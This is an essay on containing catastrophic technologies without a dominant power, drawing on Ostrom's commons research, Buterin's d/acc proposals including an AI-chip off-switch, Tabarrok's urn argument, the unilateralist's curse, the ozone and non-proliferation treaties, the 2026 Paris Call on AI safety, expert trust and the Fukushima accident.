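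Hagens objected that juries work in small groups, while the dangers are global. Kemp answered that parliaments already represent millions of people through a few hundred members, and that drawing them by lot would only change how they are chosen. He also complained that governments spend at least ten times as much on facial recognition as on improving democracy. The Irish Times praised his diagnosis but found his remedy "far too vague to inspire much confidence".

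Size seems a smaller problem than enforcement. Exxon would not have voluntarily let a jury overrule it, so a government would have had to impose one. And a country that put a jury in charge of its weapons might face a neighbour that did not. Jehn (2025), in *The people's history of collapse*, a summary of Kemp's book, gives this kind of competition as a reason hierarchies spread. Chinese emperors who took less from their subjects kept their thrones for longer, but a less extractive empire could support only a smaller army and was easier to conquer. This is Hobbes's problem of disarming first, and citizens' juries would not remove it, although they could make governments more careful about the risks they take.

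### A pasture without a ruler

Some communities have solved smaller versions of Hobbes's problem themselves. Economists often illustrate it with a shared pasture. Each herder gains by adding another cow, but everyone loses when the grass runs out. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, collected cases in which users of a shared resource had prevented such overuse themselves. Many had assumed that only a government or private ownership could do so.

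One self-governing group was Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people. In 1483 its residents signed an agreement to regulate their high pastures, forests and waste land. Outsiders who bought land there gained no right to the common pasture. From 1517 no citizen could send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. The villagers could count the cows as they went up, and each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on that count. A local official fined anyone who sent too many and kept half the fine. Villagers who knew one another and shared the pasture did most of the work, and the system lasted for centuries.

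Ostrom compared lasting arrangements like this one with others that had failed and found eight features that the lasting ones tended to share. She called them design principles but did not think any single set of rules would work everywhere.

| Design principle | How it can fail with a dangerous technology |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Anyone who copies the method becomes a user |
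| Rules that suit local conditions | The technology changes faster than the rules |
| Users can help to change the rules | Most people at risk are not users |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Dangerous work may look like ordinary research |
| Penalties start small and rise with the offence | The first offence may be the catastrophe |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | No settlement can undo the harm |
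| Outside authorities let users organize | Governments may insist on secrecy or control |
| Large systems build up in layers from small ones | One group that stays out can harm all the others |

Large group size is the easiest of these difficulties to manage. Irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines served thousands of farmers by grouping small local bodies into larger ones. Anonymity is harder to manage because a group cannot tell members from outsiders, monitor what people do, or fine those who break its rules.

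Irreversible harm is the most serious problem for Ostrom's model. A herder who breaks the rule deprives his neighbours of some grass, and a small fine may be enough to make him comply. Communities also improved their rules through trial and error. *Revisiting the Commons*, a 1999 article in *Science* by Ostrom and several colleagues, acknowledges that this method is limited because people have only one globe to experiment on. Motives can also differ, since someone spreading a deadly pathogen may want everyone to die, whereas an overgrazer wants the pasture to survive and hopes others will hold back.

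Her findings are more useful where a dangerous technology has a limited number of identifiable suppliers. In 2009, for example, several companies that make DNA to order formed a consortium to screen customers and the sequences they requested. These companies can recognize one another, agree on a standard and test it with trial orders. But a customer they refuse can go to a company outside the group, so the members may eventually need a government to make every supplier join.

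Ostrom's work shows that Hobbes was too quick to dismiss covenants without the sword as only words. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), she, James Walker and Roy Gardner gave people in a laboratory a shared resource that they could make money by overusing. Groups that could talk did much better than groups that could not, although nothing forced anyone to keep a promise. Groups that also agreed on their own system of fines, which the members enforced themselves, did better still.

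### Technologies that favour defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, hopes to make protection depend less on finding the attacker. He proposed *d/acc*, short for defensive acceleration, in his essay *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. The "d" can also stand for decentralized, democratic or differential. Buterin wants people to speed up the development of technologies that protect more than they threaten, and among those to prefer the ones that do not give anyone control over everyone else.

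He worried about concentrated power as well as extinction. He had asked his Twitter followers nine times whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolized by a single group, naming a different group each time, including companies, governments and an international body. Most chose delay every time. His followers are not typical of the public, but so many technology enthusiasts being willing to give up a decade of progress to avoid a monopoly is notable.

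One of Buterin's historical examples is Switzerland. Its mountains made it hard to invade, so it could leave much of its government to local cantons without a large neighbour conquering it. Buterin wants inventions to give everyone the kind of protection that the mountains gave the Swiss.

In biology he suggests cleaner indoor air, ultraviolet light that kills germs, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that people can make quickly. These work against both natural and engineered diseases. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an epidemic shrinks once protection blocks more than two thirds of infections. If each would infect ten, protection has to block more than nine tenths. Nobody needs to monitor laboratories, but the protection has to reach most of the places where people catch the disease, including homes.

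For computer security he favours software with a mathematical proof that it is free of certain faults, and *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. A website could, for instance, confirm that a visitor is over 18 without learning who they are. For information he praises Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter) that lets volunteers add corrections to posts. A correction appears only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful, so no editor has to decide what is true.

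Air filters and secure software seem to protect people without giving anyone much power over them. Other technologies are harder to classify as defensive. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and Tabarrok notes that cheaper ways to make vaccines may also make pathogens easier to produce. A country with a missile shield could attack others with less fear of retaliation. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can reliably predict years in advance which technologies will be safe. They also ask why speeding up some inventions while slowing others would be easier than banning the dangerous ones. Buterin can partly answer their doubt about prediction because most of his examples already exist and people can test them. That doubt is a stronger objection to deciding today which kinds of AI research are defensive.

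Someone also has to pay for dispersed protection. A company that cleans the air in its office protects people its workers meet elsewhere, but it cannot charge them. It will therefore buy too little protection unless governments, insurers or donors help, and government help means relying on a powerful actor again.

### An off-switch for AI hardware

Buterin gave powerful actors a more explicit role in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025). He had come to think that AI far more capable than people might arrive within a few years, before the defences he proposed were ready, and he considered two further measures.

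The first was legal liability. He thought users were the most natural people to hold responsible, because they decide what an AI system actually does. He also suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacked it and used it to cause a catastrophe, which would give nearly everyone a reason to improve their security. Liability needs courts, but it disperses power in one respect, because any victim can sue without waiting for a regulator. It works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company worth $1 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a thousandth of it.

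He would choose the second measure, a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware, only if he became convinced that liability was not enough. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. In one version, each large AI chip would contain a small trusted component that let the chip run only if it received three digital signatures every week, one from each of three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would authorize every chip, so the signatories could not switch off one country's machines and leave another's running. Consumer devices would be exempt.

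Compared with a licensing agency, this arrangement gives officials little room to reward friends, because a signatory could not stop its enemies' computing without stopping everyone else's. But it still concentrates an extraordinary amount of power, since any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's advanced computing, or threaten to. If each had a 5 per cent chance of misusing that power in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 14 per cent. Buterin's proposal spreads the decision to stop across three bodies, but it relies on powerful states to force manufacturers to install the component and to prevent armies from ordering chips without it.

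The pause might not last long either. If algorithms kept improving during it, they would make up for a 90 per cent cut in hardware in about two years at the slowest rate Barnett cites and seven months at the fastest. Algorithmic progress would probably slow, since researchers need computers for experiments, but consumer hardware, which the switch does not control, would gradually become more useful.

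### Finding the antidote in time

Tabarrok would not slow invention at all. He accepts Bostrom's picture of inventions as balls drawn from an urn, except that he thinks a new invention can change how dangerous earlier ones are. A black ball therefore stops being black once somebody has drawn its antidote. For example, a cheap way to make pathogens is catastrophic in a world without good vaccines but much less so in a world that has them. He assumes that a civilization with every possible technology would be stable, and concludes that the danger comes from the order in which inventions arrive.

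He concludes that people should invent widely, with many researchers drawing from the urn at once, because a danger and its antidote may then come out together. They should also invent quickly, to shorten the wait for the antidote when the danger comes first. He distrusts governments that try to choose the order of inventions. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, would stop law-abiding companies from making nuclear fuel that way, while North Korea carried on.

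The first conclusion is correct, but the benefit may be very small. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls, of which one is a danger and one is its only antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the danger comes before the antidote half the time. Drawing ten at a time reduces this to about 45 per cent, and drawing 50 at a time to about 25 per cent. Tabarrok estimates that humanity has already made more than 500 million inventions, and no increase in the number of researchers would let them draw a large fraction of an urn that large at once. The odds are worse with several dangers. If there are ten, each with one antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the chance that every antidote comes before its danger is 1 in 1,024. Several antidotes for each danger would improve the odds a great deal, and Tabarrok thinks most dangers have more than one.

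But he gives little reason to believe that every danger has even one antidote. He argues that black balls must be extremely rare, since people have made so many inventions and survived, and that white balls must therefore be plentiful. But a large number of inventions does not mean that any of them cures a particular problem. He also argues that if a civilization with all possible technology would be safe, it must have an antidote to everything. That follows, but it assumes that such a civilization would be safe, which is the point in doubt, and he admits that he cannot show it would be stable.

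Humanity's survival so far is also limited reassurance. Tabarrok calculates that a risk per invention small enough to fit that history could still become serious if the pace of invention kept growing. By 2200, people might make 3 billion inventions a year. At the highest risk per invention that would have made survival to date more likely than not, humanity would have only about a 12 per cent chance of surviving that single year. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to speed up invention, although Tabarrok offers the figure as a limit rather than a forecast.

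His case for speed depends on how much faster progress would raise the risk in each year before an antidote arrives. Suppose an antidote would normally arrive 20 years after the dangerous technology, with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in each of those years. Society would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting until then. Doubling the pace of invention would cut the wait to 10 years and raise the chance to 60 per cent. But faster progress might also put the dangerous technology in more hands. If that doubled the yearly risk to 10 per cent, the chance would be 35 per cent, about the same as at the original pace.

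Invention also takes up only part of the wait. If 10 of the 20 years were spent building factories, installing equipment and persuading people to use it, doubling the pace of research would save only 5 years, and the chance of survival would rise to 46 per cent at the original level of risk. For a pathogen that spreads around the world in weeks, the antidote would have to be in place before the outbreak. That favours Buterin's air filters, which people can install before they know what they are defending against, over a general hope that more inventors will find the right cure in time.

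## Can danger be contained without a dominant power?

Filtered air protects people from an airborne germ no matter how many actors could release one. Without such a defence, safety depends on how many actors could cause a catastrophe and how likely each is to do so. If n actors each have an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 actors at 5 per cent each, that chance is 64 per cent.

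*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) describes a hypothetical future population of 10 billion in which only 500 people have access to a "doomsday button". If each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by accident in a given decade, civilization has a 99 per cent chance of ending in that decade. To bring this down to 1 per cent, each of the 500 would have to be about 500 times less likely to press it.

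Taking the button away from 499 of them would work just as well in theory. That is the simplest case for a dominant power, but it assumes that the one person who still has a button is no more dangerous than before. Scarce materials, high costs or an agreement may also keep the number of people with buttons low, without a ruler.

### When actors affect one another

The formula overstates the danger if the actors' risks have a common source. Suppose a new technology has a 50 per cent chance of being harmless in anyone's hands. If it is not harmless, each of 20 actors has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster with it. Each actor's risk is still 5 per cent on average, but the chance of at least one disaster is 44 per cent, rather than the 64 per cent the formula gives.

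Actors can also make one another more dangerous. Competition makes them hurry, and an inventor who publishes a method makes new actors possible. If the main danger is war between nuclear states, the number of pairs that could fight grows faster than the number of states. Nine states form 36 pairs, and 25 would form 300. A small accident, however, could reduce the danger by frightening everyone into taking precautions before a large one.

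### Well-meaning people acting alone

The number of people who can act matters even when none of them is malicious or clumsy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actors who all want what is best for everyone but disagree about what that is. Each estimates the value of an initiative, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will overestimate the value enough to go ahead by mistake.

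Suppose the initiative is harmful, with a value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would go ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead rises to about 50 per cent with four actors and 97 per cent with 20. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

One of their examples resembles Szilard's story. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that fission might produce an enormous explosion, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind and told colleagues, which by their account started the British bomb project. Other physicists may have been keeping the same secret, but Rotblat's disclosure alone was enough to reveal it.

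The unilateralist's curse also applies to restraint. If five members of a council can each veto a proposal worth +1, somebody will wrongly block it 58 per cent of the time, because the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the UN Security Council, though they accept that some of these reflect national interests. Similarly, if several AI companies could each disable their rivals' computers by force, the most frightened company would decide for all of them, even if the others were right to think the danger small.

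Giving the decision to one person would remove this bias. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, does much better than letting everyone act alone. But for five actors considering the same harmful initiative, one can calculate that a majority vote does better still.

| Who decides | Chance that the harmful initiative goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 58% |
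| One member, chosen in advance | 16% |
| A majority of the five | 3% |

The vote does so well because it fails only if at least three people make the same mistake. It loses much of this advantage if the voters all rely on the same faulty information.

A vote also works only if the losers accept it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each carry out a project to alter the world's climate. Four agree to abide by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote too but intends to go ahead whatever the result. National laws cannot solve this, since the most enthusiastic country will permit what the others forbid. It is also unclear who should vote. Two of the three actors able to take an action might favour it even if almost none of the millions of people it would affect do.

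Deferring to the group can make it harder to keep powerful actors in check. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful dissenters better than unsuccessful ones, and that outsiders might deserve a vote too. The second reply seems better, because a vote among officials is a poor test of whether the public should know what they are hiding.

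### When people need to be forced

The amount of compulsion needed to contain a danger depends on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules. Under the *weakest-link* rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the least careful member provides, as with a sea wall in which each household maintains one stretch. Under the *summation* rule, efforts add up, as cuts in pollution do. Under the *best-shot* rule, only the largest effort counts, as when one country's rocket deflects an asteroid.

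The sea wall may need the least compulsion, because Hirshleifer, an economist, found that people left to themselves underprovide it less than the other two. A household's neighbours cannot make up for a stretch it neglects, so it has good reason to match their efforts. But if any of several countries could deflect the asteroid, each may wait for another to pay. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions in the laboratory and strongly confirmed them.

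The result is much less reassuring when some people do not want the wall. Someone who wants to kill people might want it to break, and a developer who does not believe the flood is real will spend nothing on it.

| How efforts combine | Example | Likely failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Keeping a dangerous method secret | One member is poor, distrustful or unwilling | Money for the poor, inspections for the distrustful, compulsion for the unwilling |
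| Total | Cutting emissions | Everyone does too little | Taxes or trade penalties, though a few can stay out |
| Best shot | Inventing a vaccine | Everyone waits for somebody else | Funding for one capable group |

Compulsion is hardest to avoid when one unwilling actor can undo everyone else's work. It is least necessary for "best-shot" protection, which one actor can provide for everyone, as with a vaccine. But such protection can also create a powerful actor, because whoever invents the vaccine may decide who gets it.

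### Ozone and the bomb

The economist Scott Barrett (1999) pointed out that states with no authority above them may be unable to sustain the outcome best for them all, because each gains by leaving the effort to others. States have sometimes sustained such outcomes anyway. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production of CFCs has almost stopped.

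*Prisoners to me, me, me*, a Times Higher Education review of Barrett's work on treaties, sets out his explanation. The health benefits were huge and the cost to industrialized countries was modest. Poorer countries received money to switch to other chemicals, and members could restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett predicted that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases would fail because controlling emissions would have cost the United States far more and it had good selfish reasons not to join.

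It also helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes instead. As more countries joined, those outside the treaty had fewer trading partners, so the pressure to join grew without any one country policing the rest. Anyone could sample the air for evidence of cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The world could tolerate catching that violation late, which would not be true of an engineered pandemic.

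Nuclear weapons had no cheap substitute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognized five nuclear states, while its other members promised not to acquire the bomb and accepted inspections of their nuclear material. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

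The number of nuclear states could make a large difference to the risk of nuclear war. If each state had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of starting one, independently of the others, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years would be 36 per cent with nine nuclear states and 71 per cent with 25.

The scarcity of fissile material probably did much to contain the danger from nuclear weapons. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, knew of a design so simple that he refused to describe it. His remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody built them, perhaps because fissile material was so hard to get. Making it takes large plants that inspectors can look for.

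Pressure from the great powers also did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to give up their weapons programmes. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The recognized nuclear states promised to negotiate disarmament, yet the United States and Russia still have thousands of weapons each.

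Neither the ozone treaty nor the non-proliferation treaty required a world ruler. The ozone treaty relied on many countries that could together punish those that stayed out, while the non-proliferation treaty relied on a few nuclear-armed states to restrain the others and left the most dangerous arsenals in place. Both dealt with governments and companies that had something to lose, and neither would have stopped the easily made bomb that Bostrom imagines.

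### Scarce chips and copied models

Training an advanced AI model is somewhat like enriching uranium, in that it depends on equipment few suppliers can make. Barnett notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that only a handful of suppliers make the special memory and lithography machines they depend on. New methods of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. No country controls the whole supply chain, so several states would have to cooperate, whether they adopted his system of monitored data centres or just refused to trade with outsiders, as members of the 1987 ozone treaty did. Their interests would be harder to align than those of the treaty's members, because countries that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators, while the most capable AI has no equally good substitute.

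Once a developer releases an AI model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only months.

The gap varies with the test. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average since January 2026 at four months on its general index. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests that developers cannot see in advance, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

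Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, as Barnett stresses. More developers are therefore likely to become able to match today's best models.

Restraining only the leading companies would therefore give defenders some months, perhaps most of a year, before others had the same ability. They could use the time to repair software or install the kinds of protection that d/acc favours. But keeping a dangerous ability out of general circulation requires restraining every developer that could train and release such a model. A single holdout could defeat this, though it involves far fewer parties than a plan to watch everyone on earth. Most of those developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most of the danger without either dominating the other. If they agree only after somebody has released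 the weights, they will have to depend on defences or on something closer to Bostrom's policing.

### The Paris Call

Some governments and companies have begun to cooperate on AI safety without either superpower. On 9 November 2026 they signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which states that no country, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone.

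Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies among its signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any Chinese company.

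The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training. They also agreed to support outside testing "where appropriate". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories committed to sharing warnings. They acknowledged that people can strip the safeguards from open models, but they set no limit on releasing such models.

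Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. The complaint is fair, since the declaration has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's trade penalties or payments to poorer members. Some of its promises could still be useful with partial membership. One company's warning about a new kind of attack can help everyone who receives it, including people in countries that did not sign. But a limit on dangerous models would also need the developers that did not sign.

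### A friendlier world

The need for any of this depends on whether people will ever discover something both catastrophic and easy to use. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) offers the *friendly world hypothesis*, which is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view. Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely to gain abilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He thinks the positions between the two views form a continuum.

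In a friendly world, societies could go on inventing freely and deal with problems as they appeared. In a 2025 essay, Nielsen cites the ozone and non-proliferation treaties as examples of this approach. He expects it to keep working in the short term but doubts institutions could adapt quickly enough if AI far more capable than people sped up discovery. He implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life, but now takes seriously the possibility of a vulnerable one.

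Both hypotheses are hard to test because they concern technologies that nobody has invented. One argument for a friendly world is that if an easy catastrophe were physically possible, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen answers that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter has occurred by chance, while people who understand physics can search for the dangerous ones deliberately. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be practically unknown there, and the inhabitants might think it impossible until somebody learned enough chemistry to start a fire that spread across the planet.

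Technologies people already understand would provide better evidence. Evidence for a friendly world would include dangerous inventions repeatedly turning out to need rare materials or large plants, skilled teams struggling to make them even with full instructions, and defences becoming cheaper faster than attacks. The short lag of open models and the falling cost of AI are some evidence against a friendly world because they make expertise less scarce, but would-be attackers may also lack other things they need.

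As Nielsen points out, fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings, and how dangerous a germ is depends on people's immunity. People therefore have some control over how friendly their world is, even without knowing which hypothesis is true.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests two further ways to reduce the danger without a dominant power. One is to map possible technologies and identify the black balls before anyone invents them. The other is to reduce the number of people who would want to use them, partly by resisting totalitarianism, which he thinks turns some of its victims against humanity. His main illustration is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A novel cannot show how often this happens, but if a system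 like the Panopticon embittered even a few thousand people that badly, it could double the number of would-be destroyers it had to catch.

A map of dangers might also help people who want to cause them. Nielsen thinks early warnings about AI inspired several people who wanted power to start what became leading AI companies. The recent history of mirror bacteria is more encouraging. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of natural molecules, and some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognize them. Before anyone had made such a bacterium, researchers who had been working on some of the basic elements joined others in explaining the danger in *Science*, and voluntarily and publicly abandoned the work. However, anyone who reads their warning also learns what to try.

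## Do powerful actors know enough, and can outsiders tell?

The researchers who warned about mirror bacteria understood the danger and published their reasons, so other scientists could check them. A government or company that asks people to rely on it may not understand the risk it is supposed to restrain, or it may understand the risk while outsiders have no way to tell. Better information would fix the first problem, but it would not help the public if the actor kept it to itself.

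### What the centre cannot see

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of why a central authority may know too little. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that an economy depends on knowledge of particular times and places. One example is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. A planning office that collected such facts as statistics would lose the details that made them useful, and its instructions would arrive after the steamer had left. Prices spread the information better. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and people all over the world use less tin without needing to know why.

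Hayek was writing about planning a whole economy, which takes much more knowledge than stopping one dangerous activity. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted that governments could ban poisonous substances. Prices cannot replace a regulator here, because the prices a laboratory faces don't reflect the danger its experiment poses to people in another country. His argument applies more to the details of a restriction than to whether to have one. The Cambridge residents who saw that laboratory technicians needed a say in their own protection had the sort of local knowledge he meant.

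The political scientist James C. Scott studied what happens when officials act on limited information. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he argued that states simplify what they govern so they can count, tax and manage it. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, for example, cared mainly about timber. They and their successors cleared the undergrowth and planted straight rows of a single species, usually Norway spruce. The first crop grew well on soil the old forest had enriched, but the second did much worse, partly because the foresters had removed the dead wood, plants and insects that kept the soil fertile.

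A limit on computing power could go wrong in a similar way. Inspectors can count chips but can't measure improvements in algorithms, so officials could report full compliance while the danger grew. Scott did not think every simplification ended in disaster, and the worst cases he described also involved planners with extreme confidence in their own science, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. This is a good reason to protect critics of a scheme, even when the scheme is worth having.

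David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, factories and habits depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. CFCs are a good example of this *Collingridge dilemma*. Chemists developed them in 1928 to replace refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not publish their warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer until 1974, when people all over the world were using them.

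Collingridge recommended favouring technologies whose faults people can discover quickly and correct easily. This advice is sensible for refrigerants, but it assumes that people will survive a fault and can then correct it. Where the first mistake could be catastrophic, a regulator may have to act on theory alone, and the warning about mirror bacteria suggests that theory is sometimes good enough to justify acting.

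### Dangers only insiders can see

Some dangers, however, are visible only to people with classified or proprietary information. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain and described a huge secret programme to make weapons from plague and other diseases, which breached a 1972 treaty. No university biologist could have worked this out from published papers. British and American officials then raised it privately with Moscow. Anyone who judged the danger from public evidence at that point would have been wrong, and the officials would have been right to disregard their view.

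But Western intelligence had badly underestimated the programme, which had been running for well over a decade. Officials' access to secrets is a reason to take them seriously, but they may still lack the information that matters.

Companies hold most of the important secrets in AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that this argument fails once unreleased models are included. Governments therefore depend on companies to tell them how fast the technology is moving, and the people best able to answer often have the most at stake.

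### Judging an expert without being one

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose reasonably between experts who disagree. This evidence is much less useful when the facts are secret and the expert has a stake in the answer.

| Evidence | How it helps a novice | With secret facts and an interested expert |
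|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One expert may answer objections that the other cannot | Critics cannot see what they need to rebut |
| Agreement among other experts | Several people may have reached the same view separately | Few people have access, and they may all use the same data |
| Credentials and other experts' appraisals | They indicate competence | They still indicate competence, but not candour |
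| Interests and biases | They show whose claims to discount | The stake may be obvious, but the truth is not |
| Track record | Past predictions may have come true | Nobody outside can check predictions made in private |

Goldman thought that a novice could seldom judge an expert's premises but might still notice who handled objections better. Secrecy largely removes that possibility, because critics have to guess at what they are criticizing. Track records are more promising. Someone who knows no astronomy cannot check the calculations behind a predicted eclipse but can see whether it happens. Nobody can build a track record of predicting the end of civilization, but a company could publish forecasts of what its models will do in six months, and outsiders could check them.

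Knowing an expert's interests helps outsiders judge a claim mainly when those interests all favor making the same claim. A tobacco company that calls smoking safe is easy to discount. An AI company's report of rapid progress is harder to judge, since it may attract regulators as well as investors.

### Five reviewers and one source

Agreement between experts is stronger evidence when they reach their judgements independently. Suppose five reviewers assess whether a power plant is safe, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right about 84 per cent of the time if they judge independently, but only 70 per cent of the time if all five repeat one source, because they are then right or wrong together.

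Even if only three of the five reviewers repeat the same source, the other two can never outvote them, so the majority is again right 70 per cent of the time. If only two do, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time.

If a plant is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and five independent reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time, their unanimous verdict will be right nearly 99 per cent of the time. If all five instead repeat one source with the same accuracy, their verdict will be right only 70 per cent of the time. The public may see the same five signatures in both cases. Goldman made the same point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, arguing that their agreement adds nothing to his word, however many of them there are.

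Independence also does not help reviewers who are usually wrong. If misleading data reduced each reviewer's accuracy to 40 per cent, a majority vote of five would be right only 32 per cent of the time, even if they judged independently.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of the plant's backup generators. The cooling systems failed and three reactors melted down.

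The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had an estimate of such a wave. In 2002 a government research body had warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's east coast. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that if an earthquake like one that struck further north in 1896 occurred off Fukushima, the water could reach 15.7 metres above sea level at the plant. The main reactor buildings stood at about 10 metres, and the plant's defences assumed a tsunami of less than 6 metres. Instead of ordering new defences, a senior executive had the company ask a civil engineering society to study the calculation method. TEPCO did not give the regulator the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

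The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it relied heavily on the companies for technical knowledge. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which interviewed more than 1,000 people and reported in July 2012. The commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. It called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Because of this capture, the regulator's view that the plant was safe gave the public little evidence beyond TEPCO's own assurances.

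In defence of TEPCO's managers, experts disagreed about the 2002 warning, and a sea wall begun in 2008 might not have been ready in time. Japanese courts acquitted former executives of criminal negligence, finding that they could not have reasonably foreseen a tsunami of that size, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025. But the standard for criminal conviction is high, and the company could have taken cheaper precautions while the experts argued, such as fitting watertight doors and putting spare generators on higher ground.

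Another operator had taken a similar precaution at its Tokai No. 2 plant after Ibaraki prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. It raised the wall protecting the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Water came in where the sealing was unfinished and stopped one of the three pumps for the emergency generators, but the other two kept working. The estimate that led to this work was public, unlike the internal company estimate that led to no action. One comparison cannot prove much, though, especially as raising the Tokai wall was a smaller job.

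### An evaluator inside Anthropic

One way to avoid this kind of dependence is to give access to outsiders who have no stake in the result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company chose this over full publication because some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would study the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

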